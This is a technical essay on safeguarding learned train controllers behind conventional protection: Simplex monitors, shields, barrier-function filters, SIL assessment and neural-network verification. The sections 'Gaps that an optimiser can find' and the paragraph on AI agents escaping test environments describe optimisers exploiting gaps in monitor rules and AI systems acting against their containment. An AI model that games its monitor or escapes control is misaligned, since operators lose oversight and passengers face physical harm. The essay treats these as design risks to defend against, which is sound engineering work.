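Near misses are more useful than accidents for estimating frequencies because there are more of them. Washington had a warning at Rosslyn four years before Fort Totten, and Spain had one at least two years before Urda. An operator can count how often a track circuit fails to detect a train, how often a standby computer takes over with the wrong data, and how often staff restart traffic without protection. Those counts could reveal a failing assumption years before accident statistics do, but they help only if somebody is responsible for acting on them.

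## Can a learned controller be placed behind a conventional protection layer?

A learned controller can in principle drive a train behind a conventional protection layer that enforces limits on speed and distance. The ATP brakes in time whatever the driving software commands, so its safety argument still holds if a neural network replaces that software. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general version of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which an untrusted controller runs the machine for as long as a simple, trusted one could still return it to a safe state.

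Researchers have used Simplex to protect real robots with learned controllers, and have put similar safeguards around learned train controllers in simulation. The protection depends on a correct model of the machine, and it can fail if sensor errors affect both the controller and the monitor at the same time. A learned controller can also be harder to protect against than a conventional one, because it can run close to the limits and reach situations that the designers overlooked.

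### The case for a learned driver

The braking calculation already assumes that the driving software does the worst it can with the train's speed, so a neural network that replaces the ATO can't do anything worse than the calculation allows for. Assessors don't have to inspect the network's internals, just as they don't have to find every bug in a conventional ATO.

The ATP's target also suits a controller whose behaviour is unknown, because it was set without assuming that the ATO rarely makes mistakes. A learned driver that ran into the speed limit on every trip would annoy passengers, but the ATP would still meet its target.

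This argument covers only the outputs that the protection layer supervises. Foreste and colleagues found that the doors, the holding brake and the traction need more protection than the speed limit provides. A cautious design would therefore let the learned controller set only the target speed and leave everything else to conventional software. The function that keeps to the timetable and saves energy needs SIL 1, but one more independent barrier that works nine times out of ten would reduce that to Basic Integrity.

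Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to much larger AI models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They would put a monitor, a verified controller and a switching mechanism around the learned part, and base the safety argument on those. They argue against making the AI model itself the trusted core of a physical system.

### How Simplex decides who drives

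*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. The high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. The safe controller is simple and may do no more than halt the machine. A safety monitor chooses between them. Engineers originally wanted this arrangement so they could try out complex new controllers on critical systems and update controllers while the system was running, and they later used it for neural networks.

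The states from which the safe controller can still rescue the machine form the recoverable set. This is smaller than the set of safe states. A train doing 80 km/h with 100 m of authority left hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, and it repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out every state that the command could produce before the next check.
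3. If all of those states lie in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If any of them lies outside, the safe controller takes over and keeps control until the machine is comfortably back inside the set.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the machine starts in a recoverable state and every permitted command leaves it in another one, it can always be rescued. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions for a closely related scheme. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action, the fallback must always be able to keep the system inside the set of recoverable states, and both must operate within their stated limits, but the proof needs no assumption about the learned controller.

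For a learned train driver, the state is mainly the speed and the distance left. In this example, the train is travelling at 60 km/h and the monitor checks twice a second. As before, the monitor allows for 1.5 seconds of runaway acceleration at 1 m/s², followed by braking at 1 m/s². The table shows how much movement authority the train must have for the monitor to permit each command.

| Command for the next half second | Authority needed |
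|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 210 m |
| Coast | 200 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 190 m |

With 205 m left, the monitor would block power but allow coasting. The last row assumes that the train brakes at 1 m/s² when the learned driver commands it. The train might brake less strongly on wet rails. Because the rule covers every state that the command could produce, a strict monitor would use a lower braking rate.

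A conventional automatic train protection (ATP) system is a Simplex monitor that does not read the controller's command. It assumes the worst possible command, so on these figures it would intervene at 210 m. Reading the command would save at most 20 m and would require a data connection from the learned controller to the ATP. On a metro, losing the 20 m is probably better than adding that connection.

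### Filters that correct the command

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely for a while. A filter leaves it in charge and changes individual commands.

One kind of filter, called a shield, enforces rules written in logic. Software builds the shield from the rules and a model of the surroundings. A shield can sit before the controller and offer it only safe actions, or sit after it and replace unsafe ones. In an early demonstration, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block by trial and error. The shield took two seconds to build. With it, the car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

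A shield's strictness depends on its settings. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that builds shields from a model and a permitted level of risk. In one test, a simulated agent on slippery ground had to avoid lava. A few violations remained when the permitted risk was 0.01 or 0.001, and even the lower of these is far too high for a train. In another test, the permitted risk was zero and the shield assumed that an opponent would make the worst possible moves. The agent persistently avoided the opponent.

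*How to ensure a safe control strategy* (Zhao, 2023) applies a shield to metro driving. It compares eleven earlier studies of learned train control. Four penalized unsafe driving during training, and two put the speed limit into the model of the train but didn't mention it in the learning algorithm. A penalty discourages speeding but doesn't prevent it, whereas Zhao's shield replaces unsafe commands. In his worked example, the limit is 120 km/h, the speed must stay between 1 and 119 km/h, and the train must coast between accelerating and braking.

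Those rules are reasonable for a comfortable run between stations, but they would be dangerous as the only protection. Taken literally, the lower speed limit would prevent the train from stopping, and the coasting rule would delay braking when the train is accelerating towards an obstacle. A real train would need its ATP outside the shield and able to override it.

The other main kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that measures how far the machine is from danger and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set. The filter changes the command as little as possible while preventing *h* from falling too fast. For a train with distance *d* left, speed *v* and guaranteed braking rate *b*, a simple choice that ignores reaction time is

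*h* = *d* − *v*² / 2*b*.

Suppose the filter lets *h* fall each second by at most a fraction α of its current value. The acceleration *u* must then satisfy

*u* ≤ *b*(α*h* / *v* − 1).

With *b* = 1 m/s² and α = 0.3 per second, a train at 60 km/h with 200 m left may accelerate at no more than about 0.1 m/s². If the learned driver commands full power, the filter reduces the command to that limit. With 170 m left, the filter brakes gently at 0.44 m/s², and with 139 m left it applies the full 1 m/s². Passengers would much prefer this gradual braking to an emergency stop.

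The filter's drawback is its complexity. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that for many machines the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and may find no solution or find one too late. Constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is also an open problem. They also consider blending, in which the system mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the trusted controller more weight near the edge of the safe region. The commands may then cancel each other out.

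The sensible arrangement for a metro is to use both a filter and the ATP. The filter can make the learned driver smoother and keep it away from the limit, while the ATP remains responsible for safety. The filter then needs no SIL, and its designers can make it as complex as they like.

### Learned train drivers so far

Most learned train controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many ways of driving in simulation and keeps those that score well on punctuality, comfort and low energy use. The energy savings look real but modest. *Energy-Efficient Automatic Train Driving by Learning Driving Patterns* (Huang) describes an early system that learned from records of human driving and used around 10% less energy than average drivers on a test rig that combined real hardware with a simulated train. *Enhanced intelligent train operation algorithms for metro train* (Huang, Lai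 and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Beijing's Yizhuang line and reports lower energy use and better comfort than manual driving.

Newer systems include a safeguard from the start. Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a network that Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake trained to drive trains, first on examples of expert driving and then by trial and error. Its memory of recent states helps it allow for slow brakes and the train's inertia. A safety filter overrides commands that would break the speed limit or leave too little room to brake. On simulated sections of about two kilometres, with gradients and changing speed limits, the system learned faster than four standard methods and used about the theoretical minimum amount of energy.

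The published version of Zhao's work, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), reports that the shielded driver met its speed and timetable constraints on sixteen simulated sections. These studies are good evidence that learned driving is efficient, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because a simulated train usually behaves exactly as the filter expects.

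Some learned controllers may be closer to deployment. *Practical Intelligent Automatic Train Operations which Optimize Switching Times Autonomously* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports successfully applying one to "the real-world case of Xi'an Metro Line 9". That could mean a real train or a simulation of the line, and part of the method is a way to build realistic simulations from little data. The controller also adjusts its own strategy as the train wears, so experts no longer have to retune it periodically, but the controller in service gradually becomes different from the one that engineers tested.

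At a trade fair in Berlin in September 2026, the Chinese manufacturer CRRC unveiled a metro train called VELLINK. Xinhua (2026) reports that CRRC's large AI model can set the train's driving strategy, but doesn't mention passenger service or the protection layer. In *综述丨绿色与AI加速融合 中国轨道交通技术亮相柏林* (车 and 朱, 2026), a CRRC expert says future trains will run, decide and schedule for themselves.

"AI-powered" can also refer to monitoring, a much less risky use. The first train for Qingdao's Line 7, a GoA4 train, has more than 2,600 monitoring points, and People's Daily's *Un tren inteligente impulsado por IA se sumará a la nueva línea* (2026) describes AI that analyses their data to catch faults early. None of these accounts clearly describes a learned controller driving trains with passengers on board.

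### When the model is wrong

The monitor has to predict what the machine will do, so a mistake in its model can let a dangerous command through. Jäger and colleagues measured this effect on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They calculated the recoverable sets for two trusted controllers in advance, which took about 100 minutes each, and then deliberately made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way.

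The first simulation used the same equations as the monitor. Looking one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and in 4,000 runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The next tests used a more realistic simulation, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and then the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
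|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A mathematically correct monitor with the shortest look-ahead let the real robot stray more than eleven metres from its path. The monitor's equations ignored wheel slip and the motors' response time. Looking further ahead made the monitor intervene earlier and left room for these errors.

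The team found the safe setting by experiment, and the original proof doesn't cover it. A different floor or a heavier load might require another value. The team suggests adding slip and motor delays to the model so that a proof could replace the tuning.

A refinement that let the monitor choose between two trusted controllers also backfired at the 0.5-second setting. With either controller alone, the real robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions. With both available, it broke the limit in three of 43 interventions because the monitor sometimes switched to the faster controller too early. Three failures are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the usual experience that a more complex protection layer has more ways to fail.

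For the test with a learned controller, the team trained a neural network to imitate a person driving the robot and set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 m, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The monitor took 0.03 ms per decision on average and 4.1 ms at worst, out of 50 ms available. These results are good, but three runs with a well-behaved network are a much easier test than the deliberate steering faults.

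Metro engineers have a strong reply to the modelling problem, because the ATP relies on a few worst-case figures rather than detailed predictions of wheel slip or motor response. The train can behave in many ways that nobody modelled, as long as it never does worse than those figures. A chemical reactor or a power grid may have no such figures, so engineers there would have to trust a more detailed model. The robot's results suggest that they should leave generous margins.

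### The price of caution

Pessimistic assumptions shrink the recoverable set, so the monitor takes over even when the learned controller is doing nothing wrong. Bansal and colleagues call this a major weakness of existing designs. In an earlier system for self-driving cars, the safety layer could respond only by stopping the car completely, which greatly reduced performance even when the learned part was working correctly.

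Under one proposal, the monitor first reports to the learned controller which constraint its command breaks and requests another command. If the new command passes the check, the monitor accepts it. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This doesn't reduce safety, because the monitor checks the second command as strictly as the first, but both checks have to finish in time.

Jäger and colleagues make their monitor less cautious in another way, by using only the part of the model that applies at the moment. A robot on a gentle curve doesn't need a recoverable set that also allows for sharp bends in both directions, so the monitor stores a separate set for each range of curves and combines those that could apply during the recovery. A metro could do something similar with gradients, provided the track data are correct.

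On a metro, this caution limits the energy saving less than it might seem, because much of the saving comes from choosing when to stop accelerating and let the train coast, which happens well inside the limits. A late train, however, has to run near the maximum speed to recover time. A learned controller would then gain little over a conventional one and would trigger the ATP most often.

### When both trust the same sensor

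Separating the software is the easier part of making the protection layer independent of the learned controller. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety software on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that splits one computer into isolated virtual computers. The network runs on ordinary Linux. The sensors, motors, monitor and fallback controller are all on the safety software's side, so it can take over if the network's output is bad or late. They tested the system on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback controller prevented failures caused by the network.

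This separation protects the safe side from the network's mistakes, but both sides depend on the same chip and sensor readings. If a sensor reads below the true speed, the learned controller accelerates and the monitor allows it.

A learned controller can make this worse than the usual common cause calculation suggests. That calculation assumes that a fixed share of failures affects both systems. But wheel sensors tend to read low when the wheels slide under hard braking, and how often that happens depends on how the train is driven. A controller rewarded in training for late, hard braking would spend more time in the conditions where the monitor's speed reading is least reliable. Evidence of independence collected with the old controller might therefore not apply to the new one.

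The standard remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, preferably of a different type, such as a radar that measures speed over the ground. Bansal and colleagues instead let the safety layer use some outputs of the learned layer, which certification standards normally prohibit. For example, a car's safety layer could use a learned lane detector to judge whether an obstacle is in the way. They allow this freely only if neither function receives data from the other, directly or through other programs.

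They also calculate how faults spread. Suppose faults in two such functions reach the car's planning software with probabilities *f*₁ and *f*₂. If both functions are faulty, the chance that at least one fault gets through is

*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂.

If each value is 0.1, the result is 0.19. The formula covers what happens once both functions are faulty, but not how often they fail together. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensors, so fog or dirt could disrupt both even though no data passes between them. A railway assessor would also want evidence about these shared causes of failure.

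### Switching back and forth

After the fallback has moved the machine away from danger, the monitor must determine when to return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the machine is just inside the recoverable set, the learned controller may push the machine straight back to the edge, causing rapid switching that engineers call chattering. On a train, passengers would feel power and braking alternate several times a minute. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable alone.

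The usual solution is hysteresis, which requires a larger margin to hand control back than to take it away. Jäger and colleagues measure the distance from normal operation with a function *V*, which falls steadily as the robot recovers. The learned controller may regain control only when *V* has fallen below a chosen fraction of its value at the edge of a small inner region. They tried fractions of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and found no systematic difference, probably because the inner region was already far from the switching boundary.

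A metro can use the cruder rule of keeping the brakes on until the train has stopped. This rules out chattering but makes every intervention disruptive for passengers, so the operator has a good reason to notice when a learned driver triggers the ATP too often.

### More demand on the protection

Frequent interventions can also increase the number of accidents. Consider a trip device, which shuts down a plant when a limit is about to be broken. Suppose it fails dangerously at a rate of 0.01 per year, and that nobody notices until the yearly test. As with the hot box detector, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about the failure rate times half the test interval:

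0.01 × ½ = 0.005.

If a conventional controller needs the device once in ten years, the accident rate is

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year,

or one accident in 2,000 years. Now suppose that a learned controller increases output by running close to the limit, and needs the device every day. Multiplying 365 by 0.005 would give nearly two accidents a year, which is impossible, because the device fails only once a century. For frequent demands, engineers have to ask whether a demand arrives between the failure and the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate *D* per year, the device fails at a rate λ and the tests are *T* years apart, the accident rate is

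λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) / *DT*].

| How often the controller needs the device | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.0005 |
| Once a year | 0.004 |
| Once a month | 0.009 |
| Once a day | 0.01 |

Daily demands on the device raise the accident rate about twentyfold, to one every 100 years. The rate can't rise further, because an accident requires a broken device, and each breakdown causes at most one accident before somebody repairs the device.

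At this point, frequent testing helps little. Monthly tests would cut the accident rate by a factor of twelve for a device that the plant needs once in ten years. For a device that the plant needs every day, they would cut the rate by about 3%, because the next demand nearly always comes before the next test.

The device's safety integrity level (SIL) can also fall, without any change to the device, if demands on it become frequent. EN 61508 grades equipment with rare demands by the probability that it fails when needed, and 0.005 is within the SIL 2 range. It grades equipment with frequent demands by the failure rate per hour, and a rate of 0.01 per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1.

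The ATP's target in a metro is already a rate per hour, so it allows for constant demand. In many industrial plants, however, the trip device's grade may depend on the controller rarely triggering it, so the safety case has to be recalculated before a learned controller is installed. One way to keep the old figure is to add an ordinary limiter that holds the learned controller some distance from the trip point. Operators can also count the trips and switch back to the conventional controller if there are more than the safety case assumed.

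Zhao's driver is designed so that its shield has to act less often. This also helps because it reduces the demand for protection against hazards the designers have thought of.

### Gaps that an optimiser can find

The ceiling of 0.01 holds only if the protection device has to fail before anyone gets hurt. If the specification omits a hazardous situation, the device can work as specified and still not intervene, so the accident rate depends on how often the controller enters that situation.

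*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss every fault its rules don't cover. The researchers gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area, and ran each method 108 times. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and leaving the road detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Adding the checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining fuel to the monitor's rules raised success to 73% and reduced entries into restricted areas from 31% of runs to 15%.

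Tsai and Hariri injected those faults themselves, but an optimiser could find a gap without any fault if entering it improved its score. Suppose a train's equipment limits each pull by the motors against the holding brake to 85 seconds, but doesn't limit how often they pull. A controller trained to leave stations quickly might learn to build up power against the brake at every stop. The brake could gradually overheat even though each pull was well within the limit.

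A conventional ATO might do this once in 1,000 years, because of a rare fault. A learned one that gained a second each time might do it at 200 stops a day, or 73,000 times a year. That is 73 million times as often, and a more reliable brake timer would not help.

Penalising the controller for triggering the protection doesn't close the gap either. The controller learns to avoid situations in which the monitor acts, and the monitor doesn't act inside the gap. Training may even push the controller towards the gap if it penalises the direct route to a better score but not behaviour inside the gap.

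Defenders of the arrangement can reply that conventional software also has unknown faults, and that the ability to find gaps in the protection is useful before the controller enters service. Engineers can train a controller in simulation solely to cause harm without triggering the protection, then fix the gaps it finds. This is worth doing, but it can't find gaps that depend on something the simulator doesn't model, such as a brake overheating.

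Restricting what the learned controller can change also helps. If it can only move the target speed a few kilometres per hour above or below a conventional profile, it has few ways to behave strangely, though it will also save less energy. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for a metro, because a conservative profile with slightly better coasting could still pay for itself, and the operator would retain most of the evidence from conventional driving.

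Besides gaps in the rules, there can be gaps in the separation between controller and monitor. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments meant to contain them, so the monitor's independence must also hold against a controller that can act on it. A small network that outputs one target speed has very little opportunity to do this, but a large model with access to the train's computers and networks has much more. Such a model should have no way to change the ATP's software, track data or sensor readings. The main-line plan to send train data to ETCS through the onboard ATO would not meet that condition.

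## Can a learned model itself be given a safety integrity level?

Engineers can set a safety integrity level (SIL) for a learned model as they would for any other function, because the SIL depends on the harm that a failure could cause, not on how the function works. Showing that the model meets its SIL is harder. The prescribed software methods mostly assume that people can read the program, and testing alone can support little more than SIL 1. Tools can prove some properties of neural networks, but not the ones that matter most for recognising a person on the track. Railway standards don't yet offer an accepted way to show that a learned model meets its SIL.

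The question matters when no protection layer can catch the model's mistakes, as when a camera system replaces the driver's lookout on a line with no other detector.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the model as a black box when they determine its SIL. Braband works for Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses railway equipment. In their view, the model needs an extensive assessment unless its errors can't hurt anyone or a simpler certified system checks all its dangerous decisions and blocks the harmful ones. Driverless metros use the second approach. A function that fits neither case needs evidence about the model itself.

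### The behaviour isn't in the code

A basic neural network computes a formula such as

*F*(*x*) = Σ *vᵢ* φ(*wᵢx* + *bᵢ*),

where *x* is the input, φ is a simple fixed function, and training sets the numbers *v*, *w* and *b*, usually called weights. The program that evaluates the formula can be short and clear. In Braband and Schäbe (2022), *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, the two engineers expect it to meet the software requirements of a SIL easily. But the same program could run a network that recognises people and one that ignores them. Only the weights would differ, and a large network has millions of them.

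*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains that a reviewer of conventional software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but nobody can point to the weights in a learned model that implement "stop for a child". Reviewers also can't find mistakes by reading the weights, although they can still test the finished model.

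Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, is nearly useless for a neural network. Dollé's small braking program has eight branches, so coverage shows when the tests have missed one. But a network performs much the same operations on every input. Thomas and Conrad point out that a single random input can achieve high coverage, so the tester learns almost nothing from it about how the model will behave on the next input.

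Correcting a mistake in a learned model is also harder. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), discusses this problem. Engineers usually design conventional safeguards so that they don't interfere with one another, and test each one separately. The effects of changing training data can't be isolated in this way. If a team adds pictures of people in dark clothing because the model missed them at night, retraining may also change how the model responds to workers in orange vests, so the team has to check every hazard again.

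As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work) into small parts, such as "straight tunnel, lights on, train approaching a platform". Engineers can then write a requirement for each part, check that the training data include that part, and test the model there. This restores some traceability, but there is still no generally accepted measure of structural coverage. They think that with enough rigour, a single learned component might reach Basic Integrity or perhaps the first safety integrity level.

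### How long a test has to run

If a system fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*T*).

This probability falls to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*T*. The table shows how many failure-free hours they need to be equally confident that the rate is below a given value. It again assumes a fleet of 100 trains running 18 hours a day.

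| Rate to demonstrate (per hour) | Failure-free hours | One train running nonstop | Fleet of 100 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4.6 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 46 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 460 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 4,600 years |

Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By this formula, their figures correspond to the strictest failure rate in SIL 1 and the most lenient in SIL 4. A function with a target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore need 3 billion hours, ten times their SIL 4 figure.

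A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, so the test must run over 50% longer to reach the original limit. If engineers retrain the model to remove the error, the hours they collected with the old model are much weaker evidence for the new one.

The number of operating hours needed for SIL 1 is manageable. Braband and Schäbe suggest running the model alongside the existing system without acting on its decisions, so a fleet could collect the hours while drivers or conventional equipment keep the trains safe. However, somebody has to know the right answer each time, because if the model overlooks a person and nobody notices, that hour is logged as free of failures.

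### Why a million images aren't a million tests

Counting decisions instead of hours seems like a faster way to show that a model has a low failure rate. After *n* correct decisions in a row, the chance of a wrong one is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and a computer can check a million images in an afternoon.

Suppose a person gets in front of a train once every 10,000 hours of running, and the target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour. To meet the target, the model can miss at most one person in 1,000, which engineers could demonstrate with 3,000 encounters and no misses. But on the real line, 3,000 encounters would take 30 million hours, the same figure as in the table. Engineers can shorten the test only by staging or simulating encounters, and the result then depends on how closely these resemble real ones.

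A simulator contains the people, lighting and camera faults that its designers thought of. It can produce many more versions of a known danger than engineers could stage, so it is good for finding errors. To estimate a failure rate, though, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs in service and whether the model reacts to a simulated image as it would to a real one.

Images from the same video are also far from independent. If the model recognises a person in one frame, it will probably recognise the same person a tenth of a second later. For clips of *m* images each, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent images as

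*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the results within a clip go together. A million images from 1,000 clips, with ρ = 0.9, are worth only about 1,100 independent ones. The limit on the error probability rises from 3 in a million to nearly 3 in 1,000.

Braband and Schäbe warn that generating extra data by resampling the original data mostly reproduces the original sample. They are more hopeful about splitting up sensor recordings and recombining the pieces into new objects, or fitting a statistical model to the data and using it to simulate more. Either approach can add new cases, but only if the recombined objects or the fitted model are realistic.

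Even a long record on real trains applies only to the mixture of conditions in which engineers collected it. Suppose that a model has run for 3 million hours without a failure, which supports a rate of 10⁻⁶, and that 1% of those hours were in heavy rain. For rain alone, the record is only 30,000 hours long and supports a rate of 10⁻⁴. If the operator then extends the line into the open, so that trains spend 10% of their time in heavy rain, the rain could contribute

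0.10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

The evidence now supports only Basic Integrity, down from SIL 1, although the model hasn't changed and has never failed. Braband and Schäbe require that the operating environment not change, which is realistic in a tunnel but much less so on a main line.

### Errors as part of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe's central argument is that a learned model is a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to points but far more complicated. Just as a fitted line rarely passes through every point, a learned model will make some wrong decisions even if its software and hardware work perfectly. They therefore give the model part of the failure budget that would otherwise all go to random hardware failures.

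Their worked example has objects of two kinds, "left" and "right", and a model that tells them apart by one measurement. The model learns a threshold from a sample and calls everything above it "right". Suppose that it is dangerous to call a left object "right". For a SIL 1 function that acts on demand, the total probability of failure may not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model:

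0.05 = α + 2γ.

Here α is the share of left objects beyond the threshold. The model estimates the average and spread of the measurements from a limited sample, so γ allows for the chance that the true values lie outside the estimated range. The paper uses α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

They assume that the measurements follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). The table shows what happens if this assumption is slightly wrong. It divides the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 in the same proportions, then replaces the bell curve with a Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has the same average and spread but more extreme values.

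| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average | 1.96 | 4.06 |
| Actual α with more extreme values | 0.026 | 0.0017 |

Using the wrong curve makes little difference at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the model makes almost 70 times as many errors as allowed. A sample of a few hundred measurements might not include any that far out. This supports Braband and Schäbe's view that tests or experience in service can justify a low SIL, but a higher one needs a model of how the data arise.

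Such models exist for some equipment, such as the coded processor, whose tiny error probability follows from the arithmetic of its signatures. Braband and Schäbe hope that the physics of a sensor might provide a similar model, and that simpler learning methods will be easier to analyse than neural networks. But a camera image of a busy station has no comparably simple structure.

One objection is that these errors aren't random. Once engineers freeze the weights after training, the same input gives the same output. Railway standards would class a repeatable mistake as a systematic failure, for which they prescribe methods rather than a rate. TR 5469 notes that people often call AI outputs probabilistic "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". Braband and Schäbe concede in their later article that a repeated error could count as systematic.

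A failure rate can still make sense, because when a network's error matters depends on outside events, such as a person in grey clothing standing in front of a grey wall, just as when a programming mistake in an interlocking matters depends on the timetable. But engineers who find the mistake in the interlocking correct it, whereas correcting one error in a network risks causing others. Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may put a safety-critical system into service when it is known to react wrongly to certain data. The railway could exclude those data and similar ones, or require validation without any errors, but they expect some errors will have to be tolerated.

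A more serious objection is that an average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur together. Suppose a model misses one person in 1,000 overall, but only when low sun shines into the camera, which happens in 1% of encounters. In low sun it misses one person in ten. Every train that passes the same place on a clear morning has the same weakness, so the second train is no more likely to stop than the first. A worn-out component usually affects one train, and the failure budget is based on failures of that kind. The model would need a separate limit for each important condition, and enough test data for each.

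### What a verifier can prove

In neural-network verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove, without sampling, that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 2 and two neurons:

*a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1).

Its output is *a* − *b*, and the verifier has to prove that this never exceeds 1. Bounding *a* and *b* separately proves only that the output is at most 2, because *a* can be as high as 2 and *b* as low as 0. The verifier therefore splits the range of *x* at 1. Between 0 and 1, *b* is always zero, so the output is *x*. Between 1 and 2, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output never exceeds 1 in either half, which completes the proof.

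Each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, compared with the 2²⁸ combinations at Namêche station. Modern verifiers avoid checking most cases one by one by calculating bounds that cover many at once, often on graphics processors. They split the range only where the bounds are too loose.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks on which researchers compare these tools. The table lists some of the tasks that the verifiers attempt, though they don't always succeed.

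| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows set rules throughout a range of flight situations |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The settings break the grid's physical limits by no more than a set amount |
| Small image classifiers (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | A particular image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
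| Larger image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | A particular image keeps its label after small changes |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | About 150,000 | A particular photograph keeps its label when selected pixels change |

For both groups of smaller image classifiers, the proposers left out images that a basic method could already verify. Proofs about particular images are therefore possible even for networks with millions of parameters, but they establish much less than a railway needs. The two small classifiers label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier can prove that a label is stable even when it is wrong.

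When a learned controller has five inputs, engineers can write a rule that covers every relevant combination of speeds, angles and distances, and a proof that the controller follows the rule applies to all of them. But nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a person. Verification therefore works best for a compact learned controller with a few physical inputs, which a speed and distance monitor can also protect.

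One way around this is to attach a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's tasks, this network draws the view of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier then has five inputs again, and can check whether the estimated distance is right throughout a small range of them. The proof covers every image the generator can draw from those inputs, but real cameras may produce others, so the proof has the same weakness as simulation.

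A proof also depends on the verifier and the computer that runs the network. Verifiers often reason about exact numbers, while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can differ between machines. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version for checking counterexamples to make such cases reproducible, but they say this doesn't remove the underlying problem. They also deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include tasks with hidden counterexamples to expose faulty verifiers. A supplier would need similar evidence for its own tool, and should leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

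### What the standards offer

The general safety standard EN 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe argue that this advice applies to systems that reorganise themselves after a fault, and doesn't rule out a frozen model that performs the function itself.

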